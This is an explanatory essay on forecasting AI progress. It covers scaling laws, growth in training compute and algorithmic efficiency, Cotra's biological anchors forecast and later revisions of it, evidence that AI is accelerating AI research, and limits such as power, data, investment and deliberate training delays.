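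The weakest step in these forecasts is inferring which tasks a model can do from its prediction error, because there is no established formula for how much better a model must predict text before it can, for example, fix a software bug. Even real technical gains may not be worth their cost. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, although the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

A scaling law looks a lot like an experience curve, but it relates removable error to compute rather than cost to cumulative production. Predicting a date from either requires a separate forecast of compute or production. Scaling laws have better evidence of cause and effect because a laboratory can train a series of models with different amounts of compute and compare them. Nobody can run a similar experiment on the solar industry by varying how much it produces.

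### How fast the inputs grow

Training compute for the leading models grows about 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Bengio and colleagues estimate the trend at a 10,000-fold increase between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year. These rates are based mostly on older models, since companies no longer disclose enough to estimate the compute used to train their newest ones.

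Better algorithms also let developers get the same result with less compute. Bengio and colleagues report that this algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, but that studies can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the uncertainty about algorithms has this effect on a five-year forecast:

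| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute after five years | Time to grow 147,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 19,000-fold | 6.0 years |
| 3x | 147,000-fold | 5.0 years |
| 6x | 4,700,000-fold | 3.9 years |

The highest forecast of effective compute is 243 times the lowest, but effective compute is growing so fast that the forecast dates for reaching the same level are only about two years apart. The difference in dates widens for larger gains. A gain that takes ten years at the middle growth rate could take anywhere from 7.7 to 12 years.

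Bengio and colleagues seem to understate this uncertainty in one place. They write that, at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But sixfold yearly gains over four years would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. The range of 10 to 100 fits yearly gains of two- to threefold.

### The biological anchors forecast

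The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI Timelines with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" means transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the forecast on four inputs: the compute required to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much companies would spend.

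Nobody could measure the first input, so Cotra based estimates of it on biology. One started from the computation in a human brain. Another estimated the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history by counting only nematode worms, because other animals added so little. Ahuja and Schmidt, who later re-examined the evolution estimate, count six of these "anchors". Cotra's weighted average of them produced a forecast centred on the 2050s.

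A simplified calculation shows how the forecast works. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and the requirement was roughly twelve orders of magnitude higher. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 22 years, until 2042. The full model gave a later date, partly because Cotra expected growth in spending to slow.

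In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's data to check some of the inputs to a later version of the model, and most of his results also apply to Cotra's version.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were quite close, even though they came before the boom in data centres. Cotra left out the growing length of training runs, but algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the error in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In the shortcut, correcting only training compute moves the date from 2042 to 2038, while correcting only algorithmic efficiency moves it to 2033. Epoch AI's figures include companies' plans for the next few years as well as past data, so they aren't purely records of outcomes.

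Cotra had taken the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image classifiers. That study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30%, reasoning that researchers can make progress on a narrow, well-defined task faster than they can reduce the compute needed for transformative AI. Later research suggested the opposite, finding much faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had said that the rate of algorithmic progress was the input with the least research behind it.

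The anchors mattered less, although critics had mostly attacked them. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, and at 10.7-fold it moves the date by one year. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, hardly changes the forecast. The audit therefore can't show whether the anchors were right, and nobody will know how much compute transformative AI needs until someone builds it.

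Two other criticisms have held up better. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two uncertain numbers, though he thought the crucial one was Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. This made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most kinds of work) would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

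The date has since moved a long way:

- In 2022 Cotra's own median moved to 2040.
- In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.
- In 2025 Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got about 2030.

Astral Codex Ten describes the last result as somewhat reassuring because it matches current opinion. But matching current opinion doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, and many of the people who hold that opinion have seen the same data on compute. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent validation as weaknesses of the whole field. For now, forecasters can check the biological anchors report's inputs but can't score the date it predicts.

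Cotra has also kept underestimating progress over shorter periods. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by September GPT-6 Astra's was roughly 40 hours.

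### When the rate stops being constant

All of these forecasts assume fairly steady growth, but the pace has already changed at least once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering to work through a problem in steps. A forecast based only on training compute leaves out this extra compute. Epoch AI also had few suitable benchmarks outside programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to other areas.

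AI doing AI research would have larger consequences. If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, progress could keep accelerating.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which estimates that its agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. If these tasks made up all of a researcher's work and the agents did their share instantly, the researcher would have worked 1.3 times as fast in March (1 ÷ 0.77) and 1.85 times as fast in October (1 ÷ 0.54). The real gain could be smaller, because someone has to check the work, or larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone.

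More finished tasks don't necessarily mean faster progress. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but also had much more compute, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. Agents also use a lot of compute. Top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

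The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, and that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The internal models make the acceleration harder to explain as a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace, which is a possible reading of the public models alone. The result also surprised close observers such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

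If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues as follows:

1. Training compute isn't growing faster than before, so algorithms have to account for the whole speed-up. They would need to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast.
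3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. By now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this may be weak confirmation. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and its framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

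Cotra's figure of ten also depends heavily on the size of the overall speed-up, which METR puts at between 1.3 and 3 times. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of about 2.7 times at the bottom of that range and 28 times at the top. If something other than AI caused part of the acceleration, the researchers may have sped up by less.

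Todd's earlier look at Anthropic's progress, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists several such causes. Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. An increase like that brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. At the time, Todd did not think faster research was the explanation. METR has since seen internal evidence that Todd had not seen, but describes much of it as open to several interpretations.

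Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Evidence from other companies looks less dramatic. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on internal tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. An agent can save a lot of time even so if its failures are easy to spot, so a large speed-up at Anthropic is still possible, but the figures are a reason to doubt that every company has one. AI is probably speeding up AI research by a meaningful amount, though how much remains very uncertain.

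Forecast dates depend heavily on whether the pace of progress doubles once or keeps doubling. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years if the pace doubled once, and three if it started at the old pace and doubled every year. Cotra's simple extrapolation of compounding progress reaches superintelligence within a year. That is a large change from the 2050s, and it depends on researchers speeding up enough to overcome both the shortage of compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

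### What could slow it down

Power is the most visible limit. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if growth continues, compared with 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre. They expect US construction to support runs of around 10 gigawatts, so power probably won't stop growth this decade, although runs at the top of the range would be out of reach. They also think chip manufacturers could support a model trained with 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by 2030, which is ten times what the current trend requires.

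Data is harder to assess. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are close to that size. Video contains far more data, but much less information per token. Models can also generate their own training data in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In subjects where answers are hard to check, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next.

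Money may be the most important limit. Bengio and colleagues name uncertainty about future investment as a major reason why capabilities are hard to predict. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, but a dollar still bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, training compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold, about 60% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

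The OECD has drawn up four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considers all four plausible. Each has a historical analogue. Stalled progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while accelerating progress would resemble DNA sequencing. The stalled scenario has AI levelling off after 2025, which has not happened.

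Companies can also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay.

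The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled a six-week delay to an Anthropic training run and found that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better algorithms when it starts. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading US companies, rather than measuring how much later the technology arrives.

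Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that, if this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in place throughout. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions. They also depend on how much new models speed up AI research, which is hard to measure, and waiting would cause almost no delay if that speedup is very small.
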